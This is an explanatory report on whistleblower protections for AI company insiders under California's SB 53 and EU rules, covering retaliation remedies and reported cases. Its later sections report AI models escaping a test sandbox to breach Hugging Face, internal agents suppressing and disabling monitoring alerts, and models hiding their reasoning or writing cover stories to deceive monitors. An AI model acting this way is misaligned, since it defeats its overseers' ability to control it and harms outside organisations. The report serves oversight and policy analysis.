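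SB 53 also protects covered employees who report to "a federal authority" but doesn't define the term. LawAI reads the term broadly but thinks it may not include members of Congress. An employee who writes to a senator's office therefore might not be protected under SB 53.

LawAI also found in January 2026 that no federal authority had established jurisdiction over the catastrophic risks that covered employees can report. The federal government has since shown that it can act against a particular model. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026, under an export-control directive that cited national security. But that order concerned a model available to the public and doesn't establish that the department could make a company restore human review of an internal one. An employee would still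 have to work out which agency might be able and willing to act.

### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office has the most clearly organised channel. It launched its whistleblower tool in November 2025 for people with a professional connection to developers of general-purpose models, or of other AI systems that it supervises. Pingen and the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describe a procedure that works as follows:

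1. The reporter submits an account in any official EU language, with documents if they have them, and can remain anonymous.
2. The AI Office confirms within seven working days that it has received the report.
3. Within 14 working days, it tells the reporter whether it has authority to handle the case.
4. It can ask questions through a secure inbox, which the reporter can answer without giving a name.
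5. It explains what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, three staff members receive all reports and need the reporter's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. Cases outside the office's remit go to the appropriate national channel. The Initiative says it can't verify how these protections work in practice.

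More than a year after the launch, the Commission does not appear to have published how many reports the tool has received or what they led to, so outsiders can't tell whether insiders use it.

CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* explains that the AI Office also runs a Complaint Tool, which lets people and organisations allege breaches whether or not they work with a developer. An employee could easily pick the wrong tool. Insiders should use the whistleblower tool, because the Commission describes the anonymous inbox as part of it.

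For the tool's first eight months, the office receiving its reports could not yet enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand documents, request access to models, evaluate them and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The maximum fine for a company with $10 billion in turnover would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

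Only 36 people were available to use these powers, according to Stan's title. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office nevertheless sent its first formal requests on 24 August. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and how they had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

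Insiders could be especially useful to officials at this stage, because a company's answer may be incomplete and 36 people can't check every claim from several large developers. An employee who knows that an answer left out an incident could tell officials which document to demand. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, adds that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act, but that future incidents may not be reportable. The AI Office may depend on employees to learn of incidents that companies have no duty to report.

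### Going public

The Whistleblower Directive treats public disclosure as a fallback. Under Article 15, a person who goes public keeps their protection if they first reported to an authority, either directly or after telling their employer, and nobody took appropriate action within the deadline. The deadline is normally three months, or six in justified cases.

They can also go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. The same applies if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or be unlikely to succeed, for example because someone might destroy the evidence or because the authority is colluding with the company.

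SB 53 doesn't protect employees who go to journalists, even when danger is imminent. The law bars companies from using contracts to stop covered employees from reporting to the recipients it lists, but journalists aren't on the list, so a confidentiality agreement can still apply to an interview.

Protecting public disclosure calls for caution, because a newspaper can't switch the review back on or inspect the model, and an article might reveal how to get around a safeguard. But if an employee in California tells the Attorney General and hears nothing, SB 53 protects no further step, except perhaps reporting to a federal authority. The Directive gives authorities a deadline, and if they miss it, the employee can take the problem to the public. California couldn't copy that rule without also setting a deadline for the Attorney General, which it hasn't done.

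Publicity can still help when officials have the power to act but don't know that they should. The employees who told Mills about powerful unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI gave American and European regulators something to ask about. They also took a risk that reporting anonymously to an authority might have reduced.

### A danger that breaks no law

Suppose the invented company had never promised human review, had told the state nothing about it and had no connection with the EU. The safety researcher might still reasonably believe that the unreviewed model could escape the company's control and kill more than 50 people. SB 53 would protect the researcher for reporting that danger, but the recipient of the report might have no way to remove the danger.

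Managers and directors could order a review even though no law required one, so reporting internally is more useful here than it would be for a violation that managers had chosen to commit. LawAI writes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene without a violation, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The Attorney General could send the report to the governor or the legislature, who might eventually change the law. A company that knew the state was watching might also restore the review voluntarily.

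Ganz and Koch are more hopeful about the Office of Emergency Services. They say SB 53 lets the office specify the details of the assessments companies must make, so it could require companies to identify concrete risks. A company that ignored a known danger would then be more likely to break the law. But SB 53 requires the office to create a mechanism for submitting summaries and doesn't expressly let it dictate what the summaries contain. A company could challenge detailed requirements on that ground.

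The AI Office would have this problem less often if the AI Act covered the model, because a practice that threatened many lives would often breach the duty to reduce systemic risks. If the Act didn't cover the model, the AI Office could receive the report but couldn't use its enforcement powers.

### What each of the four could do

The infrastructure engineer in San Francisco could start by asking a manager in writing why the review is off. If somebody disabled it by mistake, the company could fix it that day, although the state would still have a false summary. An engineer who expects a hostile reaction would do better to contact the Attorney General first, quoting the promise in the framework and giving the date the review stopped. The Office of Emergency Services' portal would be a poor choice, because no critical safety incident has occurred.

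The safety researcher has a legal right to use the internal channel and has strong enough evidence to qualify for protection. But few people know about both the missing review and the confidential summary, so a report that mentioned both would nearly identify the researcher. The researcher could report only the missing review internally and tell the Attorney General about the summary. The Attorney General's staff could then ask the Office of Emergency Services for its copy of the summary.

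As a contractor, the evaluator has no clear right to use the internal channel. They can call the Attorney General's hotline or write anonymously to the AI Office, but they would not be protected from retaliation. The company's policy might promise contractors protection, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind said theirs did. The evaluator should find out whether a court would enforce that promise before relying on it. Ganz and Koch warn that non-disclosure agreements can prevent outside evaluation organisations from raising concerns with a regulator or even the company's board.

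The engineer in Dublin can report internally, since the Directive requires companies with 50 or more workers to have a channel, or go straight to the AI Office. Reporting a breach to an EU body carries the same protection as reporting it to a national authority. Writing to California's Attorney General would be riskier, because Ireland's law sets stricter conditions for disclosures to bodies outside its list of recipients. If the AI Office did nothing for three months, the engineer could take the story to a newspaper and keep their protection, though by then the review would have been off for almost four months. They could go to the press sooner if the danger were imminent, but that would be hard to show when nobody has been hurt and the model has done nothing alarming.

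## Retaliation, its remedies and its costs

A ban on retaliation gives someone a legal claim after a company fires them for reporting it, but it doesn't physically stop the firing. The claim's value depends on how hard it is to prove, how long it takes and how much of the loss it recovers.

### Proving retaliation in California

Suppose that the infrastructure engineer in the invented case tells the Attorney General that human review is off. Three weeks later the company fires the engineer and cites poor performance. If the engineer sues under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, the case has two steps, which California's Supreme Court set out in Kruger's opinion in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc*:

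1. The employee must show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not, that retaliation was a contributing factor in the dismissal.
2. The burden then moves to the employer, which must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

SB 53 applies the same test to covered employees in section 1107.1, which FindLaw reproduces in full.

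A contributing factor can be one reason among several, so the engineer doesn't have to prove that the complaints about performance were false. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the engineer anyway. That standard generally means a high probability, though courts don't attach a percentage to it. If a judge put the likelihood at 70%, the company would win under the ordinary civil standard but may well lose under this one.

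Many claims are likely to fail at the first step. The engineer needs evidence that managers knew or suspected who had made the report, and any messages showing this are on the company's systems. An engineer who reported anonymously would first have to prove that the company had worked out who made the report.

A 2023 law, reproduced in LegiScan's *CA SB497*, creates a presumption in the employee's favour if the employer acts against them within 90 days of certain protected activities. The presumption is in section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which refers to the chapter containing section 1102.5 but not to the separate chapter that SB 53 added. The engineer could therefore probably use it, but a safety researcher who had reported a lawful danger probably couldn't. An employer can also avoid the presumption by waiting more than 90 days to act.

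Section 1102.5 also has two protections that section 1107.1 lacks. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*, section 1102.5 protects a report even if making it is part of the employee's job. It also protects someone the employer merely believes has reported or is about to.

A company could use the first omission against the safety researcher by arguing that warning managers about risk is the researcher's job. Ganz and Koch call such warnings "duty speech" and want laws to protect them explicitly. A court would have good reason to reject the company's argument, because the danger route covers only people with safety duties, and the law would do very little for them if their routine warnings didn't count.

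An employee can also complain to California's Labor Commissioner, generally within one year of the retaliation. But the department's June 2026 list of the retaliation laws that the Commissioner enforces doesn't include section 1107.1. The list may be incomplete, since SB 53 refers to administrative proceedings. Until the Commissioner confirms that the office enforces the section, a researcher whose only claim rests on having reported a danger would be unwise to count on it.

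An arbitration agreement could keep the dispute out of court. California forbids employers from making staff give up their right to sue as a condition of employment, but an injunction stops the Commissioner from enforcing that rule against arbitration agreements covered by federal law. Arbitration is usually private, so an employee could win a large award without colleagues hearing about it.

### Getting the job back during the case

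A retaliation claim can take two or three years to litigate, according to *Governor Brown Signs Bill to Significantly Alter California Retaliation Law*, a 2017 article for employers by the law firm Fisher Phillips. A temporary injunction can put the employee back to work in the meantime.

SB 53 makes this remedy fairly easy to get. The employee must show reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred, which is less than they must prove to win the case. The judge must also consider whether the company's action would deter other covered employees from using their rights. The order stays in force if the company appeals, but the company can still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct.

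An injunction does more than any other remedy to keep outsiders informed about internal use, because the witness stays inside the company. But the company could reinstate the safety researcher on a project with no access to the training code. It might cite security, since the researcher has just passed confidential information to the state. The researcher would then have to persuade the court that the new assignment was itself retaliation.

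### What the company would pay

The state penalty is small compared with what employees at these companies earn. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data in which median total pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, 44–57% of it in equity.

| Sum | Amount |
|---|---|
| Maximum state penalty for retaliation | $10,000 per employee for each violation |
| Maximum penalty when a large developer breaks its other SB 53 duties | $1 million per violation |
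| Median yearly pay of an Anthropic engineer | About $557,000 |
| The part of that pay in equity | About $245,000–$317,000 |

The $10,000 fine goes to the employee and equals about a week of their pay. A company with $500 million in revenue, the minimum for a large frontier developer, takes in that much about every ten minutes. LawAI concludes that the fine won't deter such companies, and Ganz and Koch would replace it with a percentage of revenue. They would also make managers who retaliate criminally liable because, they argue, a large company can budget for a payout.

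Damages could be much larger. An engineer who loses $557,000 a year for three years has lost about $1.67 million. A court would normally subtract what the engineer earned elsewhere, or could have earned with reasonable effort. If the engineer found a $300,000-a-year job after one year, the loss would fall to about $1.07 million. The engineer might also recover compensation for distress, and a judge can order the company to pay a winning employee's legal fees.

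Damages are also more clearly available under the violation route. The Labor Code expressly preserves an employee's right to damages for breaches of the chapter containing section 1102.5. Section 1107.1 provides for lawsuits, injunctions and legal fees but doesn't mention damages. It says its remedies add to those available under other state laws, and LawAI expects a whistleblower who sues to be entitled to damages. A company with a large sum at stake could still dispute this.

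A rough calculation shows why damages matter more than the penalty. Suppose an engineer thinks that reporting carries a 20% chance of dismissal, followed by a year without pay. The expected loss is about $111,000. A lawsuit with a 50% chance of recovering all the lost pay would reduce that to about $56,000. At the same odds, the penalty would be worth $1,000. The engineer would still expect to lose money by reporting, even without counting the stress of suing a former employer for years.

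### Whether lost equity counts

Without equity, the three-year claim would shrink from $1.67 million to between $720,000 and $940,000. Ganz and Koch write that existing whistleblower statutes don't explicitly account for equity, but that employees can probably recover it under case law. They want legislation to make this explicit, because employees need to know it before they decide whether to report.

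Even if a court agrees that equity counts, it has to value it. Suppose the engineer would have received shares worth $300,000 in the year after the dismissal, and the shares triple in value before the trial. The company would argue for $300,000 and the engineer for $900,000. If the shares had collapsed instead, the two sides would probably swap arguments. Shares in a private company are harder to value, since there may be no market price and the company may control when staff can sell.

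Employees who lose their jobs also lose their unvested equity, which they would have received only by staying. A contract can put vested equity at risk too, even though the employee already owns it, as happened at OpenAI.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement that would have barred him for life from criticising the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) says this was 85% of his family's net worth at the time.

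OpenAI backed down after the agreements became public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not take it from people who refused to sign. If that is right, OpenAI never carried out the threat, but the threat could still have kept people quiet. AIWI cites an estimate, from a post on the forum LessWrong, that such agreements had bound more than 500 former employees. Only five had publicly confirmed their release.

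In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI insiders had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about the company's confidentiality terms. They alleged that the terms required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive their right to whistleblower awards. OpenAI said that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. The complaint went further than Kokotajlo's objection because federal securities rules prohibit companies from obstructing reports to the Commission, whatever their staff have signed.

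SB 53 would have done more for the insiders who complained than for Kokotajlo, because its ban on silencing contracts protects covered employees' reports to federal authorities but not warnings to the public. A company could probably still pay a departing researcher not to criticise it in public, provided the agreement did not restrict protected reports.

### Visas

Ganz and Koch point out that many workers at American technology companies aren't US citizens, and that being dismissed can mean losing a visa and make it harder to pursue a claim. Federal rules have generally given people on H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers hold, up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave. A lawsuit that takes two years would end too late to help them meet that deadline.

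California forbids employers to retaliate by threatening to contact the immigration authorities. But a company can endanger an engineer's work visa without such a threat by firing the engineer, because the visa depends on the job. An injunction could protect the engineer if it restored the job within the 60-day grace period. If the judge took longer, the engineer might have to pursue the case from another country. Ganz and Koch propose giving whistleblowers temporary permission to stay, which only the federal government could grant, when there is reasonable cause to believe that what they reported took place.

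### How the European rules differ

Under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, the Dublin engineer would only have to show that they had made a protected report and then suffered some harm, such as dismissal. The court would then presume retaliation, and the company would have to prove that it had justified grounds. AIWI prefers this rule to California's. In *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report*, it argues that proving the report was even a contributing factor in the harm is difficult for someone who can't see the company's internal communications.

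The European rule is better for the employee at the first step, but California's may be better at the second. The Directive doesn't require clear and convincing evidence from the employer, as California does, and Irish courts normally decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities. An employer whose explanation is 70% likely to be true might therefore win in Dublin and lose in San Francisco. An engineer is better off in Dublin when there is little evidence of motive, but may be better off in San Francisco when managers have written angry messages about the report and also have a plausible complaint about the engineer's work.

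Irish law generally limits compensation for dismissing a whistleblower to five years' pay. The limit could matter to a researcher whom the whole industry refused to hire, though it would rarely matter to someone who soon found similar work. The EU Whistleblower Directive leaves fines to each member state and requires only that they be effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

LawAI criticises SB 53 for leaving out family members, whom the Directive protects. It argues that the omission matters because couples in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI. The criticism applies to section 1107.1, but section 1102.5 forbids an employer to punish one of its own employees for being related to a whistleblower. If the engineer's wife worked at the same company, she would have a claim if the engineer had reported a violation. A relative of a researcher who had reported a danger that broke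 no law might not. Unlike the Directive, Californian law offers little protection to a friend who helps prepare the report, unless the friend has also done something the law protects.

The difference is even greater for contractors. Under the Directive, ending a contract for services early can count as retaliation, so an evaluator working under Irish law could sue, while the one in San Francisco probably couldn't.

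### Dismissals with two explanations

Public disputes about retaliation at AI companies rarely turn on whether somebody lost their job. The two sides disagree about why.

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive, whom Tech Brew (2026) names as Ryan Beiermeister. She had opposed plans to allow erotic content on ChatGPT, and Sayidali and colleagues write that she had also raised concerns about child safety a few weeks earlier. OpenAI said that her departure had nothing to do with those objections and that she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague. She called the accusation "absolutely false" (KFGO, *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*). Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove the dismissal was retaliation, and that other employees will draw their own conclusions. Outsiders also cannot prove that it was not retaliation.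 Her objections concerned a public product, so the case is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats complaints about internal use.

A dispute that began in October 2026 is closer to that subject. OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. The allegations included work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). The researchers deny misconduct and say OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The three had been involved in the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, Forlini reported in *Controversy swirls at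 OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

The timing could support either account. All three had posted about AI safety in the weeks before the dismissals. On 11 September, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad he could say so. His dismissal about three weeks later looks suspicious, but the company had tolerated his public criticism until then.

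SB 53 might not protect the researchers even if they are right about OpenAI's motives. Its list of recipients doesn't include outside evaluators or the public. The researchers would have a better claim if they had also warned managers about a catastrophic risk or a violation and could show that those warnings contributed to the dismissals. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them over the information alone.

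OpenAI had given a similar reason before. In 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning, for alleged leaking, according to The Information. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers, and that the company was really reacting to a memo he had sent the board about weak security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his departure. Safety researchers often need to discuss their work with people outside their company, which gives employers a legitimate reason to worry about leaks but also a convenient pretext if they want to remove a critic.

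In June 2026 Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in California, alleging that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns. Kim now leads a think tank on AI safety, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). His complaint describes repeated warnings about the company's chatbot, Grok, including that it might encourage discrimination or help spread information about weapons of mass destruction. xAI can contest these allegations, which mainly concern a public product.

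*xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Kim left xAI in September 2025. SB 53's protections took effect in January 2026, too late for him to rely on them. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no publicly known retaliation claims under SB 53. That isn't strong evidence that companies are obeying the law, because it has been in force for only 11 months and some claims may be in private arbitration or may have been settled confidentially.

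### Harm short of dismissal

A dismissal has a date and usually a stated reason, but a company can also punish an employee in less obvious ways, such as giving them dull work, leaving them out of meetings or passing them over for promotion. Ganz and Koch count all such disadvantages as retaliation, and the Directive's list includes poor performance assessments and blacklisting. In California, an employee generally has to show that the employer's action materially affected their job.

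That could be difficult at an AI company. Suppose the safety researcher loses access to the strongest internal model two months after making a report. Their pay and title stay the same, and the company says it is giving fewer people access for security reasons. It may be telling the truth, since it has probably removed other people's access too. But the researcher can no longer do their most important work, and their next employer will see a year with no significant results. The company has also taken access away from the person most likely to notice the next problem.

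Whistleblowers can win in court and still be out of work. Lukasz Krupski reported safety concerns at Tesla and then faced surveillance and sanctions, according to AIWI. He won both his legal cases and received about £10,000 in compensation, but was still unemployed when AIWI published his story. Of the six named whistleblowers from AI and technology companies whom AIWI profiles, three have founded organisations and one still works for the company they complained about. These six selected cases aren't enough to estimate how often whistleblowers suffer.

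Being investigated can discourage people from reporting even if no punishment follows. AIWI's collection of anonymous disclosures includes a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team had built a special version of ChatGPT to trace leaks. The system reportedly had access to staff emails, documents and Slack messages, and compared news articles with internal records to find out who had known the leaked facts. AIWI didn't ask the companies in its collection to confirm such accounts. A company is entitled to look for someone who leaks trade secrets to the press, but the same system could identify someone who had written to the Attorney General if the state then asked questions that only a few employees could have prompted.

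### What insiders know and fear

There is very little survey evidence on whether AI employees know about their rights or trust the people who would receive their reports. In 2025 AIWI described preliminary results from a survey of insiders at frontier AI companies. It said that "extremely low percentages" trusted the government to respond to reports quickly and knowledgeably, and that insiders were consistently unaware of their rights. It published neither the percentages nor the number of respondents.

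AIWI published two rephrased survey answers. One American insider didn't know the company's whistleblowing procedures well and felt uncomfortable asking about them. Another wouldn't try to contact a regulator without knowing the right person or agency. Two answers can't show how common these problems are, but a written policy may not solve the first one, because employees may worry that asking for the policy will attract attention. SB 53's required notices should help covered employees with this, since the company has to provide them without being asked. Both answers predate the notices.

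AIWI and Coventry University have designed a larger survey, which is anonymous and asks staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI about awareness, barriers to speaking up and reporting channels. AIWI invites staff to respond through its website and plans to publish a report, but no results appear to have come out yet. Because respondents will be volunteers, the results may overrepresent employees who already think about whistleblowing. The most frightened employees may not answer, even though they can leave out their employer's name.

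After reviewing more than 70 cases, AIWI selected 22 to publish. Six involved named people and had unfolded over several years, while the other 16 involved insiders who spoke anonymously to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. This is some indirect evidence that many insiders now think it is too dangerous to give their names, though AIWI's choice of cases affects the numbers, and some people may prefer privacy. SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, so these 16 insiders may have trusted a reporter to keep their names secret more than they trusted a court to compensate them later.

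OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October 2026 may have made its staff more cautious. The three wrote in an open letter that their former colleagues had become "afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). OpenAI replied that they had committed a significant breach of trust and that it hadn't dismissed them for raising safety concerns. The researchers have an interest in describing the effect as severe, and nobody has published a count of how many colleagues are afraid. But even an employee who believes OpenAI may hesitate to discuss a safety problem with an outside expert, because it is now less clear which collaboration could get them fired.

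## How internal AI problems have come to light so far

So far, employees have brought to light few of the known problems with unsafe internal use of AI models. They have revealed a good deal about AI companies' products and managers, but most of what the public learned in 2026 about models misbehaving inside those companies came from a hacked company, state investigators and the developers themselves.

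### Twenty-two whistleblowing cases

AIWI published its collection of 22 cases, six named and 16 anonymous, in April 2026. According to AIWI's *Case Studies*, it focused on cases involving AI safety or frontier AI companies. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* explains that it tracked 30 anonymous cases and kept the 16 it considered related to AI safety.

AIWI takes a broad view of AI safety. One of its cases is about slow progress on building data centres. Sorting the cases by their main subject gives these totals:

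| Main subject | Named | Anonymous | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products and how companies test them | 4 | 6 | Tesla's driver-assistance system; a Meta policy that let chatbots talk romantically with children |
| Management, staffing, research and business conduct | 2 | 6 | OpenAI's exit agreements; the end of its Mission Alignment team |
| Government contracts and government use | 0 | 3 | Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use |
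| A company's internal use of its own model | 0 | 1 | The version of ChatGPT that OpenAI reportedly built to trace leaks |

The one case about internal use involved a threat to OpenAI's staff, with no sign of a catastrophic risk to anyone else. It also relied on a single key source. By contrast, more than 30 current and former xAI workers described users asking the company's chatbot, Grok, for sexual material involving children. Many people work on a public product and see its faults, so a reporter can find several who will talk.

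Three of the product cases come close to internal use. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said the company had cut safety tests from months to days. Meta engineers said a large unreleased model, Llama 4 Behemoth, wasn't ready. An xAI employee changed Grok's standing instructions, apparently without permission. Including these three raises the total to four of 22 cases, but none of the four describes an AI system doing dangerous work inside a company.

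The collection shows what employees have revealed in the past, but it is a little out of date and can't show what they would reveal about today's models. It ends in February 2026, only two months after SB 53 took effect, and most of the events in it happened when companies' internal models were much weaker. The sample is also small and dominated by two companies. AIWI attributes six of the anonymous cases to OpenAI and five to xAI, although its own list contains seven for OpenAI and six for xAI.

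### Press reports and protected channels

All 16 anonymous cases in AIWI's collection reached the public through journalists. Four relied wholly or partly on people who didn't work for AI companies, including Pentagon officials, federal employees and the leaders of nonprofits that OpenAI had subpoenaed.

The named whistleblowers used official routes more often. According to AIWI's entries, four of the six first raised their concerns internally, and five eventually took them to regulators or legislators as well as the public. Shane Jones, for example, took his complaints about Microsoft's image generator to the Federal Trade Commission and the US Senate.

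AIWI built its collection from public information, so it could hardly have included a report that stayed confidential. If an engineer tells California's Attorney General about a problem and the company quietly fixes it, there is no article for AIWI to find. The collection is therefore not evidence that protected channels don't work. It does show that many insiders will talk to a reporter without explicit legal protection, which weakens the argument that they need a statute before they will say anything.

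AIWI also found that all six named cases led to some change at the company or to more scrutiny of it. That success rate is too high to be representative, because complaints that achieve nothing seldom become well known. Some of the effects AIWI lists may have had other causes. French police raided xAI's offices days after The Washington Post published former employees' accounts of Grok, but they had probably planned the raid before the article appeared.

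### How the Hugging Face break-in surfaced

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a better test, because staff at OpenAI had a chance to notice the problem before outsiders did. In late May, an internal team saw models under test reaching the open internet from their sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them. An alert in June did not stop the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing the company's technical account, reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

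Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems and made it public on 16 July. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and knew that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but not whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out that its models had breached Hugging Face. In its July announcement, the company said its security team had discovered the models' anomalous activity (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*). But California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack,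 days later.

A third version explains much of the difference. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs events from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials. It then learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them, and that OpenAI's own models were behind the attack. So OpenAI's staff had probably noticed something wrong, as the company said, but didn't know how far the models had gone until Hugging Face told them.

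Better monitoring by OpenAI might have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* found that the safeguards the company uses on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. In this respect at least, OpenAI monitored its customers' use of AI more effectively than its own experiments.

The late-May sighting matters most for anyone who relies on whistleblowers. Some employees saw the problem about seven weeks before Hugging Face's announcement, and none of them is publicly known to have warned anyone outside the company. They may have thought it was an ordinary engineering fault that colleagues would fix, and may also have doubted that the law covered them. An employee could have reported a violation if OpenAI's framework promised to isolate models under test, but would have struggled to show that a leaky sandbox put more than 50 lives at risk.

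Kwon and Casper might classify these evaluations as development, since the models were still being tested, but the distinction made no difference to Hugging Face. More importantly, the models' actions reached another company's computers. In the invented case, the unreleased model changes code only on its developer's own systems, so no outside company would notice that the human review had stopped.

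### What California had when it sued

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after Hugging Face's announcement. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Much of its evidence comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta's office had announced its investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th, so official questioning revealed within a few weeks incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily.

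Bonta also used OpenAI's own publications. In early October, the company reported that AI agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A month later, it published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The October finding is about as relevant to unsafe internal use as any public evidence so far.

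Employees play a smaller part in the complaint's introduction. It quotes current and former OpenAI staff who warned of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. Their warning is an informed opinion about where AI development is heading, but it doesn't identify an incident or a broken rule. The introduction doesn't attribute any information to a confidential report from an employee. Bonta could have received one and left it out because mentioning it might have exposed the sender.

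The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not directly on SB 53. But some of the allegations resemble SB 53 violations, such as the claims that OpenAI ignored its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, so a violation of another statute can support a claim under it.

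Bonta may have preferred these older laws for their remedies. SB 53 provides only for penalties against a developer, while the suit asks the court to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender profits. The penalties under the Unfair Competition Law look small by comparison, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for each of the two OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, though a court could count the violations differently and reach a much larger sum.

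OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. It said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Two outside research firms did publish reports in late August, on the same day as OpenAI's (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

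OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office, but Bonta says the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered the subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If Bonta is right, an insider could help most by telling investigators which documents to demand.

Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with a list of incidents and cites news coverage for each. The list includes an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. In these three incidents, a model's actions affected an organisation outside the company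 that built it, so people outside the company had a chance to notice.

Outsiders can also compare a company's public documents with what it releases. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI's latest model release violated SB 53, and OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). This method doesn't require an insider, but it works only when the company releases something.

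### What employees told Axios

The clearest example of employees informing the public about internal models is the Axios article of 24 November 2026. In it, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. According to the article's sources, those models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some had hidden their reasoning entirely, or written a "cover story" to deceive the people monitoring them.

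Staff at two rival companies seem to have described much the same problem, and neither company disputed the central claim in its published reply. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow time for more security work.

The article is much less useful as evidence of a violation. It doesn't identify the models that hid their reasoning, the tests that revealed this or the safeguards that failed. A regulator could use it to decide what to ask, but not to show that either company had broken a promise. The technical problem also wasn't entirely new, since OpenAI had published its research on supervising more capable models a few weeks earlier.

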